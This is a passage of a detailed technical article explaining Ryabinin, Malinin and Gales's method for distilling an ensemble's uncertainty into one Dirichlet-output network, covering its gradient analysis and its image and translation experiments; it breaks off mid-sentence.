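# Max Ryabinin's work on distilling ensemble uncertainty into a single model

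## Ensembles, two kinds of uncertainty, and the origins of the paper

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task and then used together. In the simplest kind, the deep ensemble, all the members have the same design and training data and differ only in their random starting values. Each member gives probabilities for the possible answers, and the ensemble's prediction is the average. That average tends to be more accurate than a single member's prediction. Disagreement among the members is also useful because it tends to grow on inputs unlike the training data.

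Ten networks need about ten times the computation of one, and running even one in real time can be computationally demanding. To reduce this computation, developers can use distillation. They train a single network, the student, to copy the ensemble, its teacher, and then run only the student.

In *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (NeurIPS 2021), Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales studied a form of distillation that copies the members' disagreement as well as their average. The method already worked on small problems, but training broke down on tasks with a thousand or more possible answers. The stated motive is safety, because machine learning is moving into uses such as self-driving cars and medical diagnostics, where a system needs a reliable estimate of how uncertain its predictions are.

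### Data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the input itself is ambiguous, or because the model has learned too little about inputs like it. A smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 causes data (aleatoric) uncertainty, which more training will not remove. A picture of a lorry, given to a classifier of cats and dogs, should produce knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty. As Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales note in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), someone deciding where to collect more training data should look for high knowledge uncertainty rather than high data uncertainty.

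A single probability vector mixes the two, but an ensemble makes it possible to separate them. The tool is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(π) = −Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ

Here πₖ is the probability of class k. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and with three equally likely classes it is ln 3, or about 1.10. (The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat.) The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies is the data uncertainty. What remains when one subtracts the data uncertainty from the total is the mutual information, a measure of knowledge uncertainty:

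I = H( (1/M) Σₘ π⁽ᵐ⁾ ) − (1/M) Σₘ H( π⁽ᵐ⁾ )

M is the number of members and π⁽ᵐ⁾ is the prediction of member m. If every member makes the same uncertain prediction, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. If the members are each confident of something different, their entropies are low but their average prediction is spread out, so the mutual information is large.

Suppose two ensembles, each with three members, classify an input into one of three classes. The members of ensemble A predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). In ensemble B, two members predict (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and one predicts (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Both ensembles average (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so both have a total uncertainty of about 0.80 nats. The members' entropies average 0.78 in A, which leaves a mutual information of about 0.02. In B they average 0.61, which leaves about 0.20. Nearly all the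 uncertainty in A is therefore data uncertainty, while about a quarter of the uncertainty in B comes from disagreement among its members.

Researchers usually test such measures by out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means using uncertainty alone to distinguish inputs unlike the training data from ordinary ones. A detector flags every input whose uncertainty is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold traces a curve of the rate of correct flags against the rate of false alarms, and the area under that curve is the score, ROC-AUC. A perfect detector gets 100% and random guessing gets 50%. A score below 50% means the OOD inputs tend to have *lower* uncertainty than the ordinary ones.

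### What ordinary distillation loses

Distillation needs a way to measure how far the student's prediction is from the teacher's. The standard choice is the KL-divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₖ Pₖ ln(Pₖ / Qₖ)

The divergence is zero when the distributions P and Q are the same, and it grows when Q gives little probability to something that P makes likely. It also depends on the order of the two distributions. From the first member of ensemble B to the ensemble's average it is 0.12, and from the average to that member it is 0.17. Much of the later work depends on this difference.

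In ordinary ensemble distillation (EnD), the student learns by minimising the KL-divergence from the ensemble's average prediction to its own. This takes little compute and keeps much of the ensemble's accuracy. But the student receives only the average, which is identical for A and B. Perfect students of A and B would both output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and nobody could tell from that output whether the ensemble's mutual information was 0.02 or 0.20.

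One fix is to give the student a separate output for every member of the ensemble. Ryabinin and colleagues object that this models the ensemble in more detail than necessary, and that doing it well requires splitting the network into branches early, which brings back much of the computation that distillation is meant to save. Their student instead outputs a description of the whole spread of the ensemble's predictions.

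### The Dirichlet distribution and Prior Networks

The description they use is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. A draw from it is not a class but a complete prediction such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). It has one positive number per class, the concentration αₖ, and its density is

p(π) = Γ(α₀) / [Γ(α₁) ⋯ Γ(αₖ)] × π₁^(α₁−1) ⋯ πₖ^(αₖ−1)

where k here stands for the last class, α₀ is the sum of all the concentrations, and Γ is the gamma function, a smooth extension of the factorial. The fraction in front only makes the density integrate to one.

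Dividing each concentration by their sum, α₀, gives the average prediction under a Dirichlet. This sum, called the precision, also controls how tightly the draws cluster around that average. Concentrations of (70, 20, 10) and (7, 2, 1) both average (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but the first probability typically differs from 0.7 by about 0.05 when the precision is 100 and by about 0.14 when it is 10. Precision can therefore represent how much an ensemble agrees, with a high value for A and a low one for B. Setting every concentration to 1 gives a flat Dirichlet, under which all predictions are equally likely.

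Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, proposed networks that output a Dirichlet directly, with very little change to the architecture. An ordinary classifier turns its raw scores, or logits, into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. A Prior Network uses those exponentials as the Dirichlet's concentrations, so its average prediction is exactly what the ordinary classifier would output. Training is difficult because the usual loss depends only on this average, which stays the same when all the concentrations are multiplied by ten, so the loss doesn't determine the precision.

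Malinin and Gales set the target by hand. It was a sharp Dirichlet centred near the correct class for ordinary training inputs, and a flat one for inputs from some other dataset. In one test they trained on handwritten digits and used characters from other alphabets as the OOD inputs. When they added heavy noise to the images, the ROC-AUC for detecting OOD inputs from an ordinary network's entropy fell from 98.8% to 58.4%. With the Prior Network's differential entropy, which measures the spread of its Dirichlet, it fell only from 100.0% to 99.8%. But mutual information from the same Prior Network, also with noisy images, scored 22.3%, far worse than chance.

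The approach needed OOD inputs during training and worked poorly as the number of classes grew. In a follow-up, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2019) reported that Prior Networks trained with the original loss alone had a 14.7% error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against 8.0% for ordinary networks. The original loss was the KL-divergence from the target to the model, the "forward" order. Where classes overlap, this loss spreads the model's Dirichlet over several incompatible targets, which lowers its precision. Reversing the order brought the error to 7.5%, but they added that the forward order is a sensible choice if one has samples from the right distribution over predictions for every input.

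### The original EnD²

An ensemble supplies just such samples. This is the idea behind ensemble distribution distillation, or EnD², which Malinin and colleagues introduced in 2019. They first ran the ensemble on the training inputs and stored every member's prediction, not just the average. Then they trained a Prior Network to make those stored predictions as likely as possible under its Dirichlet. For one input, the loss is the average negative log-likelihood:

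L = −ln Γ(α₀) + Σₖ ln Γ(αₖ) − Σₖ (αₖ − 1) · (1/M) Σₘ ln πₖ⁽ᵐ⁾

The ensemble affects only the last term, through the average *logarithm* of each class's probability, which is enough to distinguish A from B. For ensemble A, the loss is −2.59 with concentrations (70, 20, 10) and −2.34 with (7, 2, 1), so the sharper Dirichlet fits slightly better. (The loss can be negative because a density can be greater than one.) For ensemble B, the same concentrations give losses of 16.9 and −1.16, so the flatter Dirichlet fits much better. Once the student has learned its concentrations, closed formulas give the total, data and knowledge uncertainty without sampling, and only one network has to be run.

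Malinin and colleagues tested this with ensembles of 100 networks on three sets of small images. The test error, in per cent, came out as follows:

| Dataset | Classes | Single network | Ensemble | EnD | EnD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 30.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 41.8 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.6 |

EnD² is about as accurate as ordinary distillation, slightly worse on the easiest dataset and slightly better on the hardest. The extra information should help with OOD detection, and in some tests it clearly did. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and scene photographs from another collection as the OOD data, a single network scored 75.6% ROC-AUC and the EnD student 73.8%. The EnD² student reached 83.8% using knowledge uncertainty, against 88.4% for the ensemble. Adding unlabelled images from a different dataset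 to the distillation raised the EnD² student's score to 86.5%. On CIFAR-10 the gain over a single network was much smaller, from 91.3% to 92.2%.

Without the extra images, the student would have few examples of disagreement to copy, because an ensemble's members mostly agree on their training data. On an artificial dataset of three spirals, the student had patches of low knowledge uncertainty far from any training point. Malinin and colleagues removed them by adding a ring of distant points to the distillation data. They also warned that a Dirichlet distribution may be too simple to describe the predictions of real ensembles.

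Training was already difficult at this scale because the student's Dirichlet starts near the middle of the space of predictions, while the ensemble's confident predictions are at the corners, so the two hardly overlap. Malinin and colleagues had to soften both at first by dividing the logits by a "temperature" of 10, which they then lowered to 1 during training. They report that the models would not train on the image datasets without this step.

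### The line of research at Yandex and Cambridge

Most of this work came from the University of Cambridge and Yandex, the Russian technology company. Mark Gales is at Cambridge, and Andrey Malinin wrote his doctoral thesis there before joining Yandex. In *Regression Prior Networks* (2020), Malinin, Sergey Chervontsev, Ivan Provilkov and Gales extended Prior Networks and EnD² to the prediction of continuous quantities.

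The step from single labels to sequences mattered more for the 2021 paper. A translation system chooses its output one word piece at a time, and each choice is a classification with tens of thousands of classes. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) worked out how to measure an ensemble's uncertainty over whole sentences. They introduced reverse mutual information (RMI), the average KL-divergence from the ensemble's mean prediction to each member's prediction. For the small ensembles above, RMI is about 0.02 for A and 0.23 for B, close to the ordinary mutual information. Estimating mutual information properly for sentences requires generating text from every member separately, whereas RMI can be estimated from the text that the ensemble produces anyway.

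One of their results is a strong argument for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. They gave French sentences to an ensemble that translated from English to German. The networks tended to copy the French to the output with high confidence, so total uncertainty was lower than on proper English input and scored at most 27.1% as an OOD detector, while RMI reached 79.6%. An ordinary distilled student provides only total uncertainty, so it lacks this second measure.

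The Shifts dataset, also from 2021, gave the field data from working services. Malinin, Band and colleagues collected weather records, English–Russian translations and 600,000 driving scenes, most of it from Yandex, and used ensembles as the baseline throughout. When they classified rain and snow with ten models built from decision trees, mutual information, which measures knowledge uncertainty, detected unfamiliar climates and seasons with 83.4% ROC-AUC, against 66.8% for total uncertainty. Total uncertainty was slightly better at finding the models' mistakes, so the better measure depends on the task.

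Max Ryabinin is not an author of any of these earlier papers or of Shifts. He and Malinin were both at Yandex and HSE University in Moscow when they worked on the 2021 paper on many classes. According to the paper, they contributed equally and a coin toss decided the order of their names. His own *Publications* list, which runs to 2023, has no other paper on ensemble uncertainty. Ryabinin received his doctorate from HSE in July 2023 for work on decentralized deep learning, the training of networks across many scattered and unreliable machines. His later work has mostly been on making training more efficient. In July 2026, Together AI, which provides tools for training and running AI models, listed him as its vice president of model shaping.

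## Why the original loss fails with many classes, and how the proxy target fixes it

At the minimum of the original EnD² loss, the student's Dirichlet is the one that best fits the ensemble's predictions, but with a thousand or more classes, training ends far from that minimum. Ryabinin and colleagues traced the problem to the loss's gradients, which come mostly from classes that hardly matter.

The gradient for a logit is the rate at which the loss rises as that logit rises. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises a logit whose gradient is negative and lowers one whose gradient is positive. All the logits depend on the same network weights, so if one class has a useful gradient but thousands of other classes have large ones, the weight changes will mainly reflect those other classes.

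### The gradients of four losses

The analysis compares four losses. Cross-entropy is the loss of ordinary distillation, since it differs from the KL-divergence between the average prediction and the student's only by a constant. The original EnD² loss is the Dirichlet likelihood. The remaining two are KL-divergences between the student's Dirichlet, with concentrations α, and a target Dirichlet, with concentrations β. "Forward" means from the target to the student, and "reverse" means from the student to the target. In their preprint, Ryabinin and colleagues give these gradients for the logit of class k:

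| Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | αₖ/α₀ − π̂ₖ |
| Original EnD² loss | αₖ · [ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀) − (1/M) Σₘ ln πₖ⁽ᵐ⁾] |
| Forward KL | αₖ · [ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀) − ψ(βₖ) + ψ(β₀)] |
| Reverse KL | αₖ · [(αₖ − βₖ) ψ′(αₖ) − (α₀ − β₀) ψ′(α₀)] |

π̂ₖ is the ensemble's average probability for class k, and α₀ and β₀ are the two precisions. The digamma function ψ is the slope of ln Γ, and ψ′ is the slope of ψ. (Both versions of the paper print Γ instead of ln Γ in the losses, but the gradients are correct.) When x is well above 1, ψ(x) is close to ln x. As x falls from 1 to 0.01, ψ(x) drops from −0.58 to about −100.

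Under a Dirichlet, the average of ln πₖ is ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀), so the bracket for the original loss is the student's average log-probability for a class minus the ensemble's. Cross-entropy instead compares the probabilities themselves. The difference matters a great deal for very unlikely classes. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0000001 are both practically zero, but their logarithms are −6.9 and −16.1.

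### A thousand classes at the start of training

Suppose there are K = 1,000 classes and the student is untrained, with every concentration at 1. The ensemble gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999 and divides the remaining 0.0001 equally among the other 999, about 0.0000001 each.

The student's average log-probability is ψ(1) − ψ(1000), or −7.48, for every class. The ensemble's average is almost zero for the correct class and −16.12 for each tail class. Under the original loss, the gradient is therefore about −7.5 for the correct class and about +8.6 for each tail class. The tail gradients sum to 8,624, about 1,150 times the size of the correct class's gradient. Under cross-entropy, the gradient is −0.999 for the correct class and +0.001 for each tail class, so the tail gradients together are the same size as the correct class's.

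Ryabinin and colleagues summarise this comparison in a ratio:

ρ = (1/K) × (size of the gradient for the correct class) / (average size of the gradient for a tail class)

For cross-entropy, ρ is about 1.0, and for the original loss it is about 0.0009. The target for the two KL-divergences has the ensemble's average and a precision of 100,000, so the correct class has a concentration of 99,990 and each tail class about 0.01. Forward KL lowers ρ further, to 0.00007, because the digamma function is so steep near zero that each tail gradient rises to about +104, while the correct class's gradient stays at −7.5.

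Reverse KL behaves differently because its gradient depends on the gap between the concentrations themselves. That gap is about 100,000 for the correct class and about 1 for a tail class. The gradients are −164,376 for the correct class and +101 for each tail class, so ρ is 1.6.

With 40,000 classes, as in the paper's translation task, each tail gradient under the original loss is still about 8.6, but there are forty times as many of them as with 1,000 classes. The magnitude of the correct class's gradient grows only from 7.5 to 11.2, so the tail gradients combined are about 31,000 times as large. Under reverse KL, ρ is still 1.3.

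Both the number of classes and the ensemble's confidence contribute to the failure. At the start of training, each tail gradient is roughly −ln ε − 0.58, where ε is the total probability that the ensemble leaves to the tail, so a more confident ensemble makes the gradients larger. Even with three classes, an ensemble as confident as this one would give the tail an advantage of 11 to 1. In *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023) saw the original loss diverge on an artificial problem with three classes, which they attribute to large gradients from the regions where the ensemble was confident.

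This also helps explain why the 2019 models needed a temperature. In the thousand-class example, a temperature of 10 raises the ensemble's log-probability for a tail class from −16.1 to −6.9, close to the untrained student's −7.5. But the student must eventually learn the predictions at a temperature of 1, where the gaps are large again.

### Later in training

The analysis has two more situations, both with a student precision of 90,000. Near convergence, the student gives the correct class 0.9995 and the tail the remaining 0.0005. In the other, it has made a confident mistake and gives 0.9995 to a wrong class. With the settings in the NeurIPS paper, the gradient formulas give these values of ρ:

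| Loss | Start, K = 1,000 | Start, K = 40,000 | Near convergence, K = 1,000 | Confident mistake, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Original EnD² loss | 0.0009 | 0.00003 | 0.04 | 0.000001 |
| Forward KL | 0.00007 | 0.00000007 | 0.01 | 0.0000002 |
| Reverse KL | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.05 | 22 |

When the student makes a confident mistake, the "tail" includes the class it wrongly prefers, which produces nearly all of the tail's gradient. Under the original loss, that class has a gradient of about +1.4 million, compared with −1.5 for the correct class. Training would push the wrong class down hard and barely raise the correct one.

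Near convergence, switching to reverse KL alone hardly improves on the original loss. Ryabinin and colleagues write that its ratio ρ grows and then levels off in all three situations, but with their printed settings, ρ near convergence falls from 0.05 with 1,000 classes to 0.001 with 40,000. It falls because the student's tail concentrations are far below 1, where ψ′ is very large (494 at 0.045, compared with 1.5 at 1.045). They fix this by adding 1 to every concentration in both the student and the target, which raises ρ near convergence to about 20 with 1,000 classes and about 880 with 40,000.

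This analysis covers only the first-order gradients at three chosen points, for an idealised ensemble with a perfectly even tail. It shows which classes dominate a training step from those points. A good value of the ratio ρ does not prove that training converges or that the student ends up with the right precision, and ρ does not measure whether a gradient has the right sign. Those questions need experiments, which Ryabinin and colleagues began with toy data.

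### Building the Proxy-Dirichlet target

Reverse KL needs a target Dirichlet for every input, but an ensemble gives only a few predictions. Ryabinin and colleagues point out in the preprint that these are a noisy sample, and that their real distribution may not look much like a Dirichlet. They chose to keep the ensemble's average prediction and overall level of disagreement, and to give up finer details, such as whether the members split into two opposing groups.

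The average is easy to compute. For the precision they use a formula from Minka (2000), in *Estimating a Dirichlet distribution*, which rests on Stirling's approximation to the gamma function:

β̂₀ = (K − 1) / [ 2 Σₖ π̂ₖ ( ln π̂ₖ − (1/M) Σₘ ln πₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ ) ]

The sum in the denominator looks unfamiliar, but it is the reverse mutual information. Moving the average over members to the front turns it into

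(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ π̂ₖ ln( π̂ₖ / πₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ )

which is the definition of RMI written out. The precision is therefore just (K − 1) / (2 × RMI). Multiplying the average prediction by this precision gives the target's concentrations, β̂ₖ = π̂ₖ β̂₀.

For the earlier ensemble A the RMI is 0.0240, so the precision is 2 / 0.0480, or about 41.7, and the concentrations are (29.2, 8.3, 4.2). For B the RMI is 0.227, which gives a precision of about 4.4 and concentrations of (3.1, 0.9, 0.4).

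Minka offered the formula as a starting point for a more exact, iterative fit. Completing that fit with the average held fixed gives precisions of about 42.9 for A and 5.3 for B, so the formula's estimate is close when the members agree and rather low when they don't. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022), which uses a similar proxy target, fits the concentrations by maximum likelihood after softening the predictions with a temperature of 1.5.

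### The PD-EnD² loss

The complete method, PD-EnD², minimises the reverse KL-divergence from the student's Dirichlet to the proxy with 1 added to each concentration. Dividing by the target precision and dropping constants leaves two terms:

L = −E[ Σₖ π̂ₖ ln πₖ ] + (1/β̂₀) · KL( student's Dirichlet ‖ flat Dirichlet )

The expectation E is an average over predictions π drawn from the student's Dirichlet. Ryabinin and colleagues call the first part the reconstruction term. It is never smaller than the cross-entropy between the ensemble's average prediction and the student's, so reducing it moves the student's average toward the ensemble's. Reducing it also sharpens the Dirichlet, because when the averages match, the term exceeds the cross-entropy by roughly (K − 1) / (2α₀), which shrinks as the student's precision, α₀, grows.

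The second part, the prior term, pulls the student the other way, toward a flat Dirichlet. Its weight is 1/β̂₀, which is 0.024 for ensemble A and 0.23 for B, so the pull is stronger when the ensemble members disagree more. The two terms balance when the student matches the target.

Dividing by β̂₀ also keeps the gradients at a reasonable size. In the thousand-class example, reverse KL has a gradient of −164,376 for the correct class, mostly because the target precision is 100,000. After the division, the gradient is −1.6 for the correct class and +0.001 for each tail class, close to cross-entropy's −1.0 and +0.001. Developers can then keep the learning rate and other settings of ordinary distillation. Without the division, inputs on which the ensemble agrees strongly would also have far more influence on training than inputs on which it disagrees.

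The added 1 also moves the target's average toward equal probabilities. For ensemble B, the average changes from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to about (0.55, 0.25, 0.19). This does no harm if the loss also adds 1 to the student's concentrations, since the student's unadjusted concentrations then match the target's original ones and still give the ensemble's average. But *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) restates the loss with the 1 added only to the target. A student that matched this target exactly would learn the flattened average. With 1,000 classes and a target precision of 1,000, an average probability of 0.9 would become 0.45.

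### Why the earlier use of reverse KL was different

Malinin and Gales trained Prior Networks with reverse KL in 2019 to deal with hand-set targets that conflict where classes overlap. Forward KL effectively combines those targets into a mixture with a peak in each corner, whereas reverse KL combines them into one Dirichlet whose concentrations are the average of the targets'.

With a proxy target, each input has one Dirichlet of its own, so there are no conflicting targets to reconcile. Forward and reverse KL are then both zero when the student matches the target exactly, and by the 2019 reasoning, forward KL would even be a sensible choice. Ryabinin and colleagues needed reverse KL to reach the same optimum with gradients that the tail doesn't dominate. The two directions can still lead to different results if the student can't match its targets.

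### Reading uncertainty from the student

Writing π̄ₖ for the student's average probability αₖ/α₀, the closed formulas for its uncertainty are:

| Measure | Formula for the student |
|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | −Σₖ π̄ₖ ln π̄ₖ |
| Data uncertainty | Σₖ π̄ₖ [ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(αₖ + 1)] |
| Mutual information | total uncertainty − data uncertainty |
| RMI | Σₖ π̄ₖ [ln π̄ₖ − ψ(αₖ) + ψ(α₀)] |
| Expected pairwise KL | (K − 1) / α₀ |

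The expected pairwise KL is the average KL-divergence between the predictions of two ensemble members picked at random with replacement. Malinin and Gales showed that it equals the sum of mutual information and RMI. All three measure knowledge uncertainty, but only mutual information is exactly the difference between total and data uncertainty. For a Dirichlet, the expected pairwise KL depends only on the precision and the number of classes. Two inputs with the same precision therefore have the same expected pairwise KL, even if the student puts nearly all its probability on one class for the first input and spreads it across classes for the second.

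The small ensembles give an idea of how much the proxy preserves. These are the values for the ensembles themselves and for their proxies, before the addition of 1:

| Measure | Ensemble A | Proxy for A | Ensemble B | Proxy for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.196 | 0.172 |
| RMI | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.227 | 0.282 |
| Expected pairwise KL | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.423 | 0.455 |

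The proxies keep the large difference between A and B. For B, individual values are off by as much as a quarter, partly because the precision is approximate and partly because three predictions may not resemble draws from a Dirichlet. These errors matter less for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which depends only on how the values rank, than for uses that need exact values.

In PD-SEnD², the version for sequences, the student outputs a Dirichlet for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is averaged over the tokens. The score for a whole translation is the average of the token-level measures over its length and over several candidate translations.

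## The authors' experiments on toy data, images, speech and translation

By the gradient analysis, the original EnD² loss should do worse as the number of classes grows. Ryabinin and colleagues compared it directly with PD-EnD² only on toy data, an extended version of the spirals that Malinin and colleagues used in 2019. Each class is one spiral arm in the plane, and the network has to tell which arm a point belongs to. The table gives the error on held-out points, in per cent, and the median precision:

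| Classes | Single, error | Ensemble, error | EnD², error | PD-EnD², error | Ensemble, precision | EnD², precision | PD-EnD², precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.48 | 1.1 | 1.98 | 1.22 | 14,351 | 279 | 4,414 |
| 6 | 1.93 | 1.6 | 2.38 | 1.57 | 10,276 | 13.6 | 2,791 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 4.92 | 0.61 | 8,860 | 11.8 | 2,692 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.5 | failed | 0.52 | 6,049 | failed | 3,985 |

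With 10 classes, the original EnD² loss gives about eight times the error of PD-EnD², and with 20 it doesn't converge. An untrained 10-class student with every concentration at 1 has a precision of 10. The trained EnD² student's precision was 11.8, so it had learned almost nothing about how strongly the ensemble agrees. PD-EnD² also overstates the disagreement, but its precision is always at least a quarter of the ensemble's.

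The comparison is not quite even. Some points on the arms have enormous precisions, which sometimes crashed the PD-EnD² training, so its networks had an extra normalisation layer before the output. According to Ryabinin and colleagues, this layer prevented crashes without improving the results, and adding it to the original method stopped that method from converging. They also left out the temperature schedule to compare the losses on their own. With that schedule, Malinin and colleagues had trained networks with the original loss on 200 classes, so its failure at 20 without the schedule does not show that the best version of the old method would fail there.

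Ryabinin and colleagues give no numbers for the original loss or forward KL on the three large tasks. They write that neither would even begin to converge there. They instead compare PD-EnD² with single networks, ordinary distillation (EnD) and the ensemble itself.

### Accuracy and calibration on ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. The ensemble was ten ResNet-50s, a widely used image network. Besides accuracy, the authors measured expected calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. If a model is right 70% of the time when it is 80% confident, the gap is 10 points. The calibration error is the average of these gaps across groups of predictions with similar confidence, with larger groups given more weight.

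Three further test sets show ImageNet's classes in unfamiliar forms. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as blur to the ordinary test images, and ImageNet-R has artistic renditions. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, made ImageNet-A by collecting photographs of ImageNet classes and deleting those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. Each cell gives accuracy and then calibration error, both in per cent:

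| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 75.9 / 4.8 | 39.1 / 11.3 | 35.0 / 21.3 | 4.4 / 51.1 |
| EnD | 77.0 / 1.6 | 40.6 / 5.8 | 37.0 / 15.8 | 3.7 / 46.8 |
| PD-EnD² | 77.1 / 1.6 | 40.6 / 4.7 | 36.9 / 12.1 | 3.7 / 42.9 |
| Ensemble | 79.0 / 2.3 | 43.5 / 4.5 | 38.8 / 9.8 | 3.9 / 42.0 |

The student that learns the spread of the ensemble's predictions is as accurate as the one that does not. Both recover about two-fifths of the ensemble's gain over a single network. On ordinary images, they are also equally well calibrated, and better calibrated than the ensemble.

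The difference between PD-EnD² and ordinary distillation appears on the shifted images. On ImageNet-R, PD-EnD² has a calibration error of 12.1%, against 15.8% for ordinary distillation. On ImageNet-C it nearly matches the ensemble, and its advantage is largest for the most severe corruptions. None of the models is well calibrated on ImageNet-A, where the PD-EnD² student is right 3.7% of the time but has an average confidence of about 47%.

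ImageNet-A is also the only set on which single networks are the most accurate. Ryabinin and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's members make the same mistakes on these images and that averaging their predictions reinforces those mistakes. This fits how the set was built, since Hendrycks and colleagues chose photographs that a network with the same architecture as the ensemble's members had misclassified.

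### Detecting unfamiliar images

The OOD detection task is to distinguish the ordinary ImageNet test images from each of the shifted sets and from ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside the 1,000 classes. Each cell gives the ROC-AUC in per cent, first for total uncertainty and then for knowledge uncertainty, which is measured by mutual information. MIMO is a rival method, described below.

| Model | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
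|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 50.7 / – | 85.8 / – | 79.9 / – | 83.0 / – |
| EnD | 48.8 / – | 87.2 / – | 80.8 / – | 83.9 / – |
| PD-EnD² | 52.1 / 53.2 | 86.8 / 84.7 | 80.2 / 77.4 | 83.7 / 81.9 |
| MIMO | 49.8 / 57.9 | 86.4 / 85.1 | 79.1 / 81.3 | 83.4 / 87.0 |
| Ensemble | 54.6 / 61.2 | 88.8 / 87.2 | 82.0 / 78.1 | 86.1 / 84.4 |

Ryabinin and colleagues conclude that the student comes close to the ensemble in all cases. That is fair for ImageNet-A, C and R, but the extra information is of little use on these sets. Total uncertainty is the better detector for both the student and the ensemble, and the ordinary EnD student scores 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than PD-EnD² on all three sets, whichever measure PD-EnD² uses.

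Knowledge uncertainty should matter most on ImageNet-O, because its objects are new to the networks. The set was also designed to be hard. Hendrycks and colleagues took images from a larger version of ImageNet, removed the 1,000 standard classes, and kept 2,000 images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes anyway. This explains why a single network's total uncertainty scores 50.7%, practically chance. Separately trained networks can still be confident in different classes, and the ensemble's disagreement is somewhat informative.

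The student hardly learns it. Ryabinin and colleagues also scored the Proxy-Dirichlet target itself, computed from the ensemble's predictions on the test images, which makes it possible to see where the signal disappears:

| Measure on ImageNet-O | Ensemble | Proxy target | PD-EnD² student |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMI | 62.7 | 62.9 | 53.1 |
| Expected pairwise KL | 62.7 | 62.7 | 53.2 |
| Mutual information | 61.2 | 56.2 | 53.2 |

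Measured by RMI, the proxy target keeps all of the ensemble's advantage, but the student loses most of it. The target does well partly by construction. Its precision is (K − 1) / (2 × RMI), so its expected pairwise KL is exactly twice the ensemble's RMI and must rank the images in the same order. Mutual information has no such guarantee, and by that measure more than half of the loss is already present in the target, before the student is trained. The target's mutual information scores 56.2%, which is closer to the ensemble's score for total uncertainty (54.6%) than to its score for mutual information.

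The student probably failed because it learned from ImageNet's training images, on which the ensemble's members mostly agree. Malinin and colleagues improved detection in 2019 by adding unlabelled images from another dataset, but the ImageNet experiment includes no similar test.

Images of this kind remain difficult for much stronger networks. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's own test images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. They tested eight classifiers with 21 detection scores each. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the ordinary images, the best combination still accepted 64.4% of the photographs that belong to no class.

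### A comparison with MIMO

MIMO, short for "multi-input multi-output", gets several predictions from one network without training an ensemble first. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, changed only the first and last layers, so that the network takes several images at once and gives a prediction for each. During training the images are different, and each output has to classify its own. The other images don't help with this, so the outputs come to rely on largely separate parts of the network. When the trained network is used, every input receives the same image, and the outputs act as a small ensemble. For one network that Havasi and colleagues measured, MIMO increased computation by 0.01%.

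MIMO needs spare capacity, and a ResNet-50 doesn't have enough for two independent subnetworks on ImageNet. Havasi and colleagues therefore gave both inputs the same image 60% of the time during training, which lets the subnetworks share some of what they learn. Their version reached 77.5% accuracy. Ryabinin and colleagues rebuilt it with two outputs and got 76.8%. The original code was written for Google's TPU chips, while Ryabinin and colleagues ran theirs on GPUs, so their figures may understate MIMO's performance.

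MIMO is better than PD-EnD² at detecting unfamiliar images by knowledge uncertainty, which measures disagreement between predictions. It leads on all four image sets, by 0.4 to 5.1 points, and on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R it also beats the full ensemble. Capturing this disagreement is the reason to distil a distribution at all. Ryabinin and colleagues write that MIMO is comparable but that their method tends to perform better. That holds for total uncertainty, where PD-EnD² leads on all four sets by 0.3 to 2.3 points, and for calibration, where MIMO has the higher error, at 2.7% on ordinary images and 17.6% on ImageNet-R. They note that MIMO's main limitation is the lack of an obvious way to extend it to sequences.

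### From single labels to translations

A translation has no fixed list of possible answers, so a student can't output one Dirichlet over all of them. In PD-SEnD², the student instead outputs a Dirichlet for each token, given the source sentence and the tokens so far, and the proxy target comes from the ensemble's predictions at the same position. This treats the ensemble as averaging its members' predictions at every token rather than over whole sentences. Malinin and Gales had found that token-level averaging gave slightly better translations.

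To translate, the student uses beam search, which extends several promising partial translations in parallel, here five, and drops the less likely ones. The uncertainty of the input is then an average over the finished candidates:

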